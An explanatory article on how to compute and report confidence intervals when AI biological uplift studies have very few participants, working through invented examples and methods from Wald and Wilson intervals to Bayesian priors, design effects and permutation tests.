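# Reporting uncertainty in AI uplift studies with few participants

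## Uplift studies, small samples and what a confidence interval says

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually give volunteers the same task and let some use an AI model and the internet while the rest use only the internet. Governments and AI developers are particularly interested in biology, because a model that helped an untrained person do skilled laboratory work might also help someone who wanted to cause harm. Biological uplift studies are expensive and often have few participants. Results from so few people are uncertain, and researchers usually express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the result, though some reports don't include one.

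### Ten people and one task

Suppose a laboratory recruits ten people who have never done laboratory work. The researchers randomly assign five to use a chatbot and the internet, and five to use the internet only. Everyone has three days to complete the same harmless procedure. A technician who does not know who had the chatbot marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Three of the five people with the chatbot pass, compared with one of the five without it.

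The numbers are invented but realistic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with two groups of five people, one with AI and one without. Three people in the AI group and one in the other group completed the work at the first attempt. A pilot study is a small study to find out whether and how a larger one can be done.

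Each group in such a comparison is called an arm. The pass or fail mark is the primary outcome if the researchers named it in advance as the result that would answer their main question. Naming it in advance matters because even ten people produce many measurements (hours spent, mistakes, steps reached, second attempts), and some of these will favour the chatbot by chance.

The unit of randomisation is whatever the researchers assigned at random, here a single person, and the sample size is the number of those units. If each of the ten people had tried eight tasks, there would be eighty results but the sample size would still be ten, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The same applies when researchers randomise teams. RAND, a research institute, ran an early trial of whether chatbots helped people to plan biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024),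 a review of such work, gives the number of participants as 45. But RAND assigned whole teams to one condition or the other, so the sample size for statistical purposes was the number of teams, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives as 15.

Studies commonly express the effect as a difference or a ratio between success rates. In the invented study, the success rates are 60% and 20%, so the difference is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 3. Either figure can mislead without the other. A rise from 1% to 3% also has a ratio of 3, but it adds only two successes per hundred people.

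Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the chatbot raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study with five people in each arm has about a 14% chance of reaching the conventional 5% significance level on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Reaching that level would require all five people with the chatbot and at most one without it to pass, or four with it and none without it. If the chatbot raised the rate to 80%, power would be about 38%. To detect the increase from 20% to 60% four times out of five, the researchers would need between 20 and 30 people per arm.

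### What the 95% refers to

Newcombe's method, one of several for small counts, gives the difference in this invented example a 95% confidence interval of about −16 to +73 percentage points. The chatbot could have made people worse at the task, or it could have enabled most people to complete a task that most would fail without it.

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If researchers repeated the same study many times, each time with new volunteers from the same population, the counts would vary, and so would the intervals. If the method works as intended, 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. The researchers have only one interval, and they cannot tell from their data whether it is one of those that do.

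A 95% confidence interval of −16 to +73 contains the effects that fit the data tolerably well, and values near the middle generally fit better than values at the ends. Zero is in that range, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they don't show that the effect is zero. The interval is very often misread as a 95% probability that the true effect lies between −16 and +73. That claim needs a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from a prior, an explicit assumption about which effects were plausible before the data came in. Nor does the interval mean that 95% of individual people would gain an amount in that range.

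The interval's width depends heavily on the number of participants. If arms of fifty had produced the same success rates, 30 passes against 10, Newcombe's method would give an interval of about +21 to +55 points. A reader could then reject the idea that the chatbot had no effect. The headline figure would still be 40 points, so the two studies would look identical if neither reported an interval.

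### Errors that the interval leaves out

The calculation behind a confidence interval accounts only for chance in who took part and which arm they were assigned to. It assumes that the rest of the study is sound. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 guidelines, separates statistical precision from three other questions: whether the outcome measures the right ability, whether AI access caused the difference, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. Strength in one of these four areas does not make up for weakness in another.

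The sample may not represent would-be attackers. Researchers can't recruit a random sample of them, so they use stand-ins, often students. In the largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices from the Boston area to AI plus internet or to internet alone, and 81% of them were undergraduates. The trial's confidence interval describes how the result might vary among people like these. A determined attacker with money and two years to spare may differ from them in ways that a larger sample of similar people would not reveal.

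The task tested may be a poor proxy for real-world risk. Hong and colleagues tested separate laboratory skills and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who passed every test had not completed the whole process. The choice of task can greatly affect the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. In the laboratory trial, the corresponding ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The intervals do not overlap, so chance in sampling is an unlikely explanation for the gap; the two teams measured different abilities. Both intervals could be sound, and a reader interested in real-world risk would still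 have to decide which task came closer to it.

Control participants may use AI. If one in five of the internet-only group consults a chatbot and gets the full benefit, a true difference of 40 points shrinks to 32, and the confidence interval centres on the wrong number. Recruiting more people would only narrow the interval around that number. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network and asked about cheating afterwards. Four of the 76 control participants admitted occasional use, and excluding them changed no conclusion. Smaller studies are more vulnerable, because one such participant would make up a fifth of a five-person control arm.

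### Why biological studies stay small

Uplift studies are not generally tiny. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 practitioners about 16 studies they had run or were running. The samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Fifteen of the 16 were randomised trials with at least two arms.

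Those figures pool biology, the main subject of six of the studies, with software engineering, medicine and other fields where recruiting is easier. Of the 53 people Paskov and colleagues approached, 16 took part, and only one of them worked for an AI company, so developers' in-house studies are probably under-represented. Studies of hands-on laboratory work are among the smaller ones. Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies of this kind as rare, and say they were either pilots with ten participants or fewer, or short, or both.

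Uplift studies are often small partly because few people can give up the time they require and laboratories have limited bench space. In one study, 153 novices came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Los Alamos procedure took three days per attempt, with observers watching for safety. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that the whole process, from designing a protocol and getting ethical approval to interpreting the results, takes weeks to months.

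Cost also limits sample size, though people disagree about how much. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models, puts the cost of a study with enough participants in the millions of dollars. It puts the cost of developing a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that can be reused cheaply on each new model, in the tens to hundreds of thousands. In a post published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, one of the organisers of the 153-person trial says it cost $1.9 million. He considers that comparable to the cost of the leading biology benchmarks and thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. He also notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another AI model to an existing trial is straightforward. That is an argument for running a few large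 shared studies rather than many small ones.

Security rules can shrink a study further. If the task or the model is sensitive, the organisers may admit only people with clearance, which can leave few eligible participants in a specialised field. It is hard to tell from published work how often this happens, but Paskov and colleagues do document the effect of secrecy on publication. They did not expect three of the 16 studies to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and one interviewee complained that it is often unclear from a developer's model card whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

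Release schedules also limit sample size. According to the METR post, a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, and four new frontier models came out while the eight-week trial was running. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for the reports in which developers publish their model evaluations, likewise describes evaluators working under intense time pressure on commercial schedules. A team with three weeks can run ten people through a short task, but not 150 through a long one.

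### Two readings of one result

In a second version of the invented study, with one number changed, one person in each arm passes. The researchers report that they observed no difference between the arms, and they give no interval.

It is true that this ten-person study found no uplift, but a reader could object that the study was too small to find any. The interval for this result, again by Newcombe's method, runs from about −45 to +45 percentage points. That range includes the 40-point uplift from an AI system that tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%.

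The power calculation supports the same conclusion. If the chatbot made no difference and everyone had a 20% chance of success, a study of this size would give a non-significant result more than 99% of the time. If the chatbot tripled the success rate, the result would still be non-significant about 86% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore almost as likely when the chatbot triples success as when it has no effect, so it should hardly change a reader's mind.

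Larger studies can have the same problem. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size to have 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder, and only 5 of 76 controls (6.6%) and 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded. They calculated afterwards that, at the control arm's success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The published interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, so the two percentages alone are not enough to conclude that AI was useless or a slight hindrance.

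A small study can still be useful. The Institute of Medicine's *Small Clinical Trials* (2001) considered medical trials that cannot recruit enough patients for adequate power, and judged that their usefulness may be "diminished, but not completely lost". A study with ten participants can show where novices get stuck, or that a task is too easy to separate the arms, but it can rarely rule out an effect.

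That limitation is especially serious for biological risk. SecureBio warns that readers may take a result to mean "no risk" when the right reading is "this design can't see the risk", and argues that wrongly ruling out a biological danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm. A developer who makes this mistake may release a model with weaker safeguards, when the right reading would call for more evidence first. Developers could tell which reading the data support from the width of the interval.

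## How to calculate an interval from a handful of participants

The right method for a small study depends on what the researchers recorded. A pass or fail, a score out of 100 and results on eight tasks per person each need a different calculation. A spreadsheet can do most of these calculations. The intervals below are 95% intervals unless stated otherwise, and they assume that one participant's result does not affect another's.

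### Pass or fail in one arm

Nearly all introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. If a share p of n people pass, the interval for the true success rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, and five results are too few to rely on that approximation.

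The Wald interval fails most clearly when none of five participants passes. Both p and the standard error are then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if success were impossible. Having no passes is common in small studies of hard tasks. If each person has a 20% chance of passing, about a third of five-person arms will have no passes. Other counts can give limits below 0% or above 100%. The interval runs from 17% to 103% for 3 of 5 and starts at −15% for 1 of 5.

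Two older methods avoid both problems. E. B. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but changes where the standard error comes from. The Wald method calculates it from the observed rate. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate in turn, calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Take 0 of 5 again. A true rate of 30% would give a standard error of 20 points, so the observed 0% is about 1.5 standard errors away and 30% stays in the interval. A true rate of 50% would give a standard error of 22 points, which puts the observed result 2.2 standard errors away, so 50% drops out. The dividing line falls at 43%. In general the limits are:

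(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, is called exact because it is calculated from the probabilities of the counts themselves, not from a normal approximation. If 3 of 5 participants pass, the lower limit is the success rate at which three or more would pass only 2.5% of the time, which is 14.7%. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would pass only 2.5% of the time, which is 94.7%. A spreadsheet can find both limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If x of n people pass, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of the beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. When nobody passes, the lower limit is 0%, and when everybody passes, the upper limit is 100%.

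| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| Coverage if the true rate is 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% |

The bottom row gives each method's coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A study of five people has only six possible results, so readers can check the coverage by adding up the probabilities of the results whose intervals include the true rate, 20%. A "95%" Wald interval would miss the true rate in a third of such studies.

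Researchers who evaluate AI models face the same problem, because specialised benchmarks may have only a few dozen questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with a known success rate and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Wald intervals fell short of their stated coverage at every size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even with three questions. These results also apply to studies of people, as long as each person contributes one pass or fail.

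Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice as largely a matter of taste once the Wald interval is ruled out. In its calculations, Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, and the lowest was 89%, for 11 results and a true rate of 95%. With only five participants, coverage can fall to about 83%. This happens when the true success rate is just under 3.6%, because the Wilson interval then misses it if even one participant passes. Rates that low are realistic for novices attempting hard laboratory work, so Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice there, though its interval is wider.

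### The difference between two arms

The main question in an uplift study is how far apart the arms are, which requires an interval for the difference rather than one for each arm. In the study of ten people, 3 of 5 passed with the chatbot and 1 of 5 without it. Subtracting opposite ends of the two Wilson intervals gives too wide a range for the difference. The lowest value is the chatbot arm's lower limit of 23% minus the control arm's upper limit of 62%, or −39 points, and the highest is +85. Each extreme assumes that chance moved both arms' results far from their true rates at once and in opposite directions.

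Robert Newcombe's method, published in 1998, combines the two Wilson intervals in a way that allows for this. Call the success rates p₁ with AI and p₂ without it, and the Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂. The limits for the difference are then:

lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

For the lower limit, the AI arm's rate of 60% is 36.9 points above its lower Wilson limit, and the control arm's rate of 20% is 42.5 points below its upper Wilson limit. Squaring the two distances, adding them and taking the square root gives 56.3, and subtracting that from the 40-point difference between the arms gives about −16. For the upper limit, the AI arm's rate is 28.2 points below its upper Wilson limit, and the control arm's rate is 16.4 points above its lower one. These distances combine in the same way to 32.6, and adding that to 40 gives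 about +73. The interval isn't symmetric around 40 because the Wilson intervals aren't symmetric around the two rates.

The Wald method for a difference adds the two arms' squared standard errors, takes the square root and multiplies it by 1.96 to get the margin on each side of the observed difference. Here it gives −15 to +95 points. The lower end is close to Newcombe's, but the upper end is 22 points higher. The choice of method hardly matters in larger studies. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide to statistical software, compares the methods on a trial with 36 responders out of 154 in one arm and 12 out of 77 in the other. Wald gives −2.7 to +18.3 points and Newcombe gives −3.6 to +17.5.

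Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, tested several methods with ten people per arm over the whole range of possible success rates. The Wald interval's coverage was below 93% for 88% of the pairs of rates they tried, compared with 7% for Newcombe's interval. They also proposed adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each arm and then using the Wald formula, which reduced the figure to 1%. In the ten-person example, this changes 3 of 5 to 4 of 7 and 1 of 5 to 2 of 7, and gives an interval of −21 to +78 points. The interval is centred on 29 points rather than the observed 40 because the imaginary results pull both arms towards 50%.

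Newcombe's interval is still approximate, so its coverage can fall below 95% for some pairs of success rates. An exact interval for a difference guarantees at least 95% coverage for every pair. It is much harder to calculate than an exact interval for one arm, because a difference of 40 points could mean 60% against 20%, or 45% against 5%, and the guarantee has to hold for every such pair. Peer and Azriel (2023), in *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions*, used a computer to search for the shortest intervals that meet this condition. Their intervals are 1.5% to 5% shorter than the best existing ones, and they recommend using them when both arms have fewer than 15 people. Their published tables are useful because PSI AIMS found only one R package that calculates an exact interval for a difference, and warns that it can take prohibitively long to run. Four R packages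 offer Newcombe's interval, which can also be worked out on a pocket calculator.

Some studies report a ratio of success rates instead. The usual interval for a ratio works on its logarithm, and x₁ and x₂ here are the numbers of people who passed:

ln(p₁/p₂) ± 1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

The ratio in the example is 3, and converting the limits back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.45 to 20. This method is another large-sample approximation, so the limits are rough. The ratio is so uncertain mainly because only one person passed in the control arm. If two had passed, the ratio would have been 1.5, and if none had, it would have been impossible to calculate.

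### When nobody passes

A study of a difficult task may well end with no passes in an arm. The natural question is then how high the true success rate could be, and a one-sided limit answers it. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 5 participants completes a task, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 45%, so almost half of similar people might still be able to complete it. If none of 10 does, the limit is 26%. A limit below 10% requires at least 29 participants, all of whom fail.

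The Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 of 5 ended at 52% rather than 45% because it is two-sided. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, even though only the upper end is in doubt when nobody passes. Either limit is legitimate, but a report has to state which it uses, or readers comparing two studies may mistake a difference in convention for a difference in results. Both limits apply to the success rate in one arm. Uplift is the difference between two arms, and if nobody passes in either of two five-person arms, Newcombe's method gives an interval of −43 to +43 percentage points.

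The rule of three is a well-known shortcut that puts the upper limit at 3/n. It works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which brings the exact formula very close to 3/n. For small n, the rule's limit is too high. It gives 30% for 0 of 10, 60% for 0 of 5, and 100% for 0 of 3, where the exact limit is 63%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons only for more than 30 patients.

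In a letter published in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Richard Browne calculated that 3/n exceeds the exact limit by 20% or more whenever n is below 9. He suggested using 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 44.8% for 0 of 5 and is within about 1% of the exact limit when n is 3 or more. His letter gives the exact formula with 0.95 where it should have 0.05, which would make the limit for 0 of 5 only 1%. The reply to his letter corrects this error.

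The rule of three overestimates the upper limit, so it will not make a model look safer than the exact limit would. But it saves no effort, because any spreadsheet can calculate the exact limit.

### Scores

A score contains more information than a pass or fail, so the same number of people can give a more precise answer. Suppose the technician in the ten-person study had marked each attempt out of 100, and the five people with the chatbot had scored 45, 55, 60, 70 and 80, while the five without it had scored 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60. The averages would be 62 and 45, a difference of 17 points.

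The standard method is the t interval. For one arm it is:

mean ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The multiplier t replaces the 1.96 used with the normal distribution. It is larger because researchers must estimate the spread from the same few scores and may underestimate it. When the sample is very small, t is much larger than 1.96, which makes the interval much wider.

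| People in the arm | t | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 90 points in each direction with two participants and about 25 with three. Adding the third participant narrows the interval more than adding any later one.

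The scores with the chatbot have a standard deviation of 13.5, so the interval for that arm is 62 ± 17. The standard error of the difference between the arms is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), which is 7.8 points, and t for two arms of five is about 2.3. The interval for the difference is therefore −1 to +35 points, which includes zero. If the researchers had used 1.96 instead of 2.3, they would have got +2 to +32 and concluded that the chatbot helped.

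The t interval is exact only if the scores follow a normal distribution, and five scores are too few to check that. It stays roughly accurate under moderate departures from normality but not extreme ones, such as a task on which most people score 0 and a few score 100. It is also a poor choice for passes and fails coded as 1 and 0. Bowyer and colleagues tried it on the difference between two small sets of such results. It had better coverage than the Wald interval, but the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful.

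Researchers who do not want to assume a normal distribution can use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It requires only that the scores be independent and have a fixed minimum and maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% interval for an average is:

mean ± √(ln(2/0.05)/2n)

With five people, the half-width of Hoeffding's interval is 0.61, so the chatbot arm's average of 0.62 has an interval from 0.01 to the top of the scale. For the difference between two arms of five, the half-width is 0.86. These intervals are so wide because the method allows for the worst possible distribution of scores, however tightly the actual scores cluster. Narrowing a single arm's interval to ±0.1 would take 185 people. For a handful of participants, Hoeffding's interval mainly shows how much of the t interval's precision comes from assuming a normal distribution.

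The bootstrap also avoids that assumption, and is popular because it works for almost any statistic. A computer draws a new sample from the observed scores, putting each score back after drawing it, and calculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The method treats the observed scores as representative of the population, but three people are too few to represent it well.

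Suppose the scores are 45, 60 and 80. A bootstrap sample of three has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of being all 45s. That is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom, so the interval starts at 45, and by the same reasoning it ends at 80. The bootstrap interval for three people is therefore the range from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are as likely to fall above the true average as below it, all three will fall on the same side in a quarter of studies, and the interval will miss the true average. Its coverage is then 75% instead of the intended 95%. The t interval for the same three scores runs from 18 to beyond 100.

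Drawing more bootstrap samples does not help, because they all come from the same three numbers. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each bootstrap interval and still found coverage well below the stated level in small data sets. When every result is the same, the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

### Bayesian credible intervals

A Bayesian analysis uses the data to update a prior. For passes and fails, a convenient prior for an arm's success rate is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* successes in *a* + *b* attempts. The update adds the number of passes to *a* and the number of fails to *b*. The result is the posterior distribution, and its middle 95% is the credible interval.

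The most common prior is uniform, with a = b = 1, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. In the ten-person study, the chatbot arm's 3 passes and 2 fails give a beta posterior with parameters 4 and 3, and the control arm's 1 pass and 4 fails give one with parameters 2 and 5. To get an interval for the difference, a computer draws a few thousand random values from each posterior, subtracts one from the other each time and takes the middle 95% of the results.

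A sceptic might choose a different prior. If earlier studies of similar tasks lead her to expect about 20% of novices to pass, with or without a chatbot, she could use a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8 for each arm. This prior puts 95% of its probability on success rates between 3% and 48%.

| | Uniform prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the uplift | 29 points | 13 points |
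| 95% credible interval | −20 to +71 points | −17 to +43 points |
| Probability that the chatbot helps at all | 88% | 81% |
| Probability of an uplift above 40 points | 33% | 4% |

The two analyses of the same ten people give similar answers on whether the chatbot helps. But the probability of a large uplift, which matters most to someone worried about misuse, differs between them by a factor of eight. The sceptical prior has so much influence because it carries as much weight as data from ten people in each arm, twice as many as took part. With fifty people in each arm and the same success rates, the two estimates of the uplift would be 38 and 33 points.

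The uniform prior also makes assumptions about the chatbot's effect. Before anyone has attempted the task, it implies an 18% probability that the chatbot raises the success rate by more than 40 percentage points, compared with about 1% under the sceptic's prior. Winkler and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding a neutral prior is greatest when nobody passes. Statisticians use several priors meant to contain little or no information, and when 0 of 10 participants pass, their 95% upper limits range from almost zero to 23.8%.

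Statisticians disagree about how to choose a prior for a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout so that the data determine the interval. They note that informative priors are controversial because the choice can be arbitrary. In their simulations, Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had good coverage even for very small samples. Winkler and colleagues argue instead, in their reply to Browne and Eddings, that researchers with a small sample must think hard about the prior because they have so little data to outweigh it.

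A developer who chose a sceptical prior for its own model could make almost any small uplift study look reassuring. A uniform prior prevents this, but it gives half its weight to success rates above 50%, which is unrealistic if novices almost never complete the task. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting how the result changes under other reasonable priors, which addresses both concerns. If the report also gives the raw counts, readers can repeat the calculation with their own prior.

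### Several tasks per person

Giving each person several tasks is cheaper than recruiting more people, but it adds less information than the same number of results from different people would. How much less depends on the correlation ρ (rho), which measures how closely one person's results resemble each other. At ρ = 0, a person's result on one task doesn't help predict their result on the next. At ρ = 1, each person either passes every task or fails every task, so the extra tasks add no information.

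Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each person does m tasks, it equals:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. Ten people who do eight tasks each produce 80 results. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 80 results are worth about 18 independent ones. With twenty tasks each, the ten people would produce 200 results worth only about 19 independent ones, and no number of tasks could raise the figure above 20. Twenty people doing four tasks each would also produce 80 results, but those would be worth 32 independent ones.

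Ignoring the correlation can make an inconclusive result look like an effect. Suppose each arm has five people who each do eight tasks, and the chatbot arm passes 24 of 40 attempts while the control arm passes 8 of 40, so the success rates are again 60% and 20%. Newcombe's method with 40 results per arm gives an interval of +19 to +57 points, which excludes zero. Dividing the 40 results by the design effect leaves the equivalent of about 9 independent results per arm, and the interval widens to −5 to +68 points, which includes zero.

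The correction is only as accurate as the value used for ρ, and ten people are too few to estimate ρ well. Researchers can take a value from earlier studies or show the interval for several values. They can also avoid estimating ρ by giving each person a single score, such as the share of tasks passed, and calculating a t interval from the five scores in each arm. This accounts for the correlation because people who are consistently good or bad make the scores more spread out. The same approach works for teams, with one score per team.

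Some more elaborate methods need larger samples. Clustered standard errors, for example, estimate the correlation from the data and widen the interval accordingly. Bowyer and colleagues tested them on benchmark questions that came in related groups and found that they too gave intervals with the wrong coverage when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

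The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards institute's guidance on AI evaluation statistics in 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. The same distinction applies when people do the tasks. An interval that accounts only for the choice of participants describes uplift on those eight tasks. To make a claim about laboratory work in general, the researchers also have to treat the tasks as a sample, which is small too. NIST recommends mixed models, which separately estimate the variation between questions and within them. These models make more assumptions than a simple average does, and a study with ten people provides little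 data for checking those assumptions.

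## When no usable interval exists

Researchers who publish a result without an interval may say that calculating one was not feasible. This can mean that their method cannot produce an interval at the stated level whatever the participants do, that it can produce one only under an assumption that cannot be checked against the data, or that the interval is very wide.

A wide interval can still be usable. One test is whether different results from the same study would have changed it. In the study of ten people, 3 of 5 passed with the chatbot and 1 of 5 passed without it, which gave an interval of −16 to +73 percentage points. If all five people with the chatbot had passed and all five without it had failed, Newcombe's method would have given +39 to +100, and the researchers could have ruled out that the chatbot made no difference. The interval depends on what the participants did, so its width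 is part of the result.

Even a very wide interval is worth reporting. When nobody passes in either arm of five, the interval for uplift runs from −43 to +43 percentage points, which excludes an uplift of 50 points but not one of 40. Researchers may withhold such an interval for other reasons, such as secrecy, but they can still calculate it.

### Too few people for the method

Some methods really do need a minimum number of people. The simplest example is an interval for a median, the score that half the population would fall below. The range from the lowest score to the highest, which is also the bootstrap interval for three people, misses the median only if everyone lands on the same side. With n people, the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, and the coverage of the range is therefore:

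1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The range from the lowest to the highest observed score has an 87.5% chance of containing the population median with four people, 93.75% with five and 96.9% with six. Five people cannot provide a 95% interval this way, because there are no more extreme scores to widen the range. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*, give the general condition that n must be at least log₂(2/α), where α is the error rate the researchers will accept. For 95% coverage, α is 0.05 and n must be at least 5.3, so the study needs six people. With fewer, their method returns the entire number line.

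Paul and Kuchibhotla also describe a method that works with five participants. The researchers choose a reference score before they see the data and, if necessary, extend the range of the five scores to include it. The interval then misses the median only if all five scores fall on the same side of the median as the reference, which has a probability of at most 1/32, so coverage is at least 96.9%. However, because the interval always contains the reference score, it can never show that the median differs from it. With four participants, this method no longer guarantees 95% coverage, and Paul and Kuchibhotla cite an older proof that no method can do so with finite limits for every distribution.

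A study with five people per arm can report the full range of scores in each arm as an interval for the median, along with its actual confidence level. Penn State's *19.1*, a page from a statistics course, works through the five-person case and prefers the full range, at about 94%, to the range from the second score to the fourth, which covers the median only 62.5% of the time. It advises choosing the interval before collecting the data. In the ten-person study, scores in the chatbot arm ran from 45 to 80, so the researchers could report that range as a 93.75% interval for the arm's median.

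When a permutation test compares two arms of three people each, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the chatbot makes no difference. In that case, each person would have scored the same in either arm, and chance alone decided which scores ended up together. The six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 equally likely ways, and the test does not need to assume that they follow a normal distribution. The chatbot arm has the three highest scores in one of these divisions and the three lowest in another. A two-sided test counts both extremes, which gives the minimum of 2/20.

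The researchers turn the test into an interval by supposing that the chatbot adds a fixed number of points to everyone's score. They subtract that number from each score in the chatbot arm and run the test again. The 95% interval consists of all the numbers that the test does not reject at the 5% level. With three people per arm, the p-value never falls below 0.10, so the test rejects nothing and the interval includes every number.

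Eight scores can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is low enough for a finite 95% interval to exist. Arms of three and five are also enough (2/56), but arms of three and four are not (2/35, or 0.057). A study with three people per arm can still report a 90% interval. If the scores were 45, 60 and 80 with the chatbot and 30, 45 and 50 without it, that interval would run from −5 to +50 points.

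| Method | Smallest study with a finite 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, for a success rate | 1 person |
| t interval, for an average score | 2 people |
| Lowest to highest score, for a median | 6 people, or 5 with a reference score chosen in advance |
| Permutation test, for a difference in scores | 4 people per arm, or 3 in one and 5 in the other |
| Any method that assumes nothing about the distribution, for an average with no upper limit | No sample is large enough |

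These are the minimums for an interval to exist, but an interval that exists may still be nearly useless. If a study has one participant and that person passes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.5% to 100%. The table shows that a study too small for one method is often large enough for another, so a claim that no interval was feasible means little without the method and confidence level.

### Averages that no sample can pin down

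The last row of the table comes from a theorem that Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. The theorem is about the average of an outcome with no fixed limits.

Suppose researchers record how many hours people take to finish a task with no deadline. In one population, everybody takes about 10 hours. In another, 999 people in 1,000 take about 10 hours and the remaining person takes 50,000. The averages are 10 hours and 60 hours. Yet a sample of five from the second population has a 99.5% chance of including none of the slow people, in which case it looks just like a sample from the first. A method with 95% coverage in both populations would have to give an interval that reaches 60 hours even when all five people in the sample took about 10.

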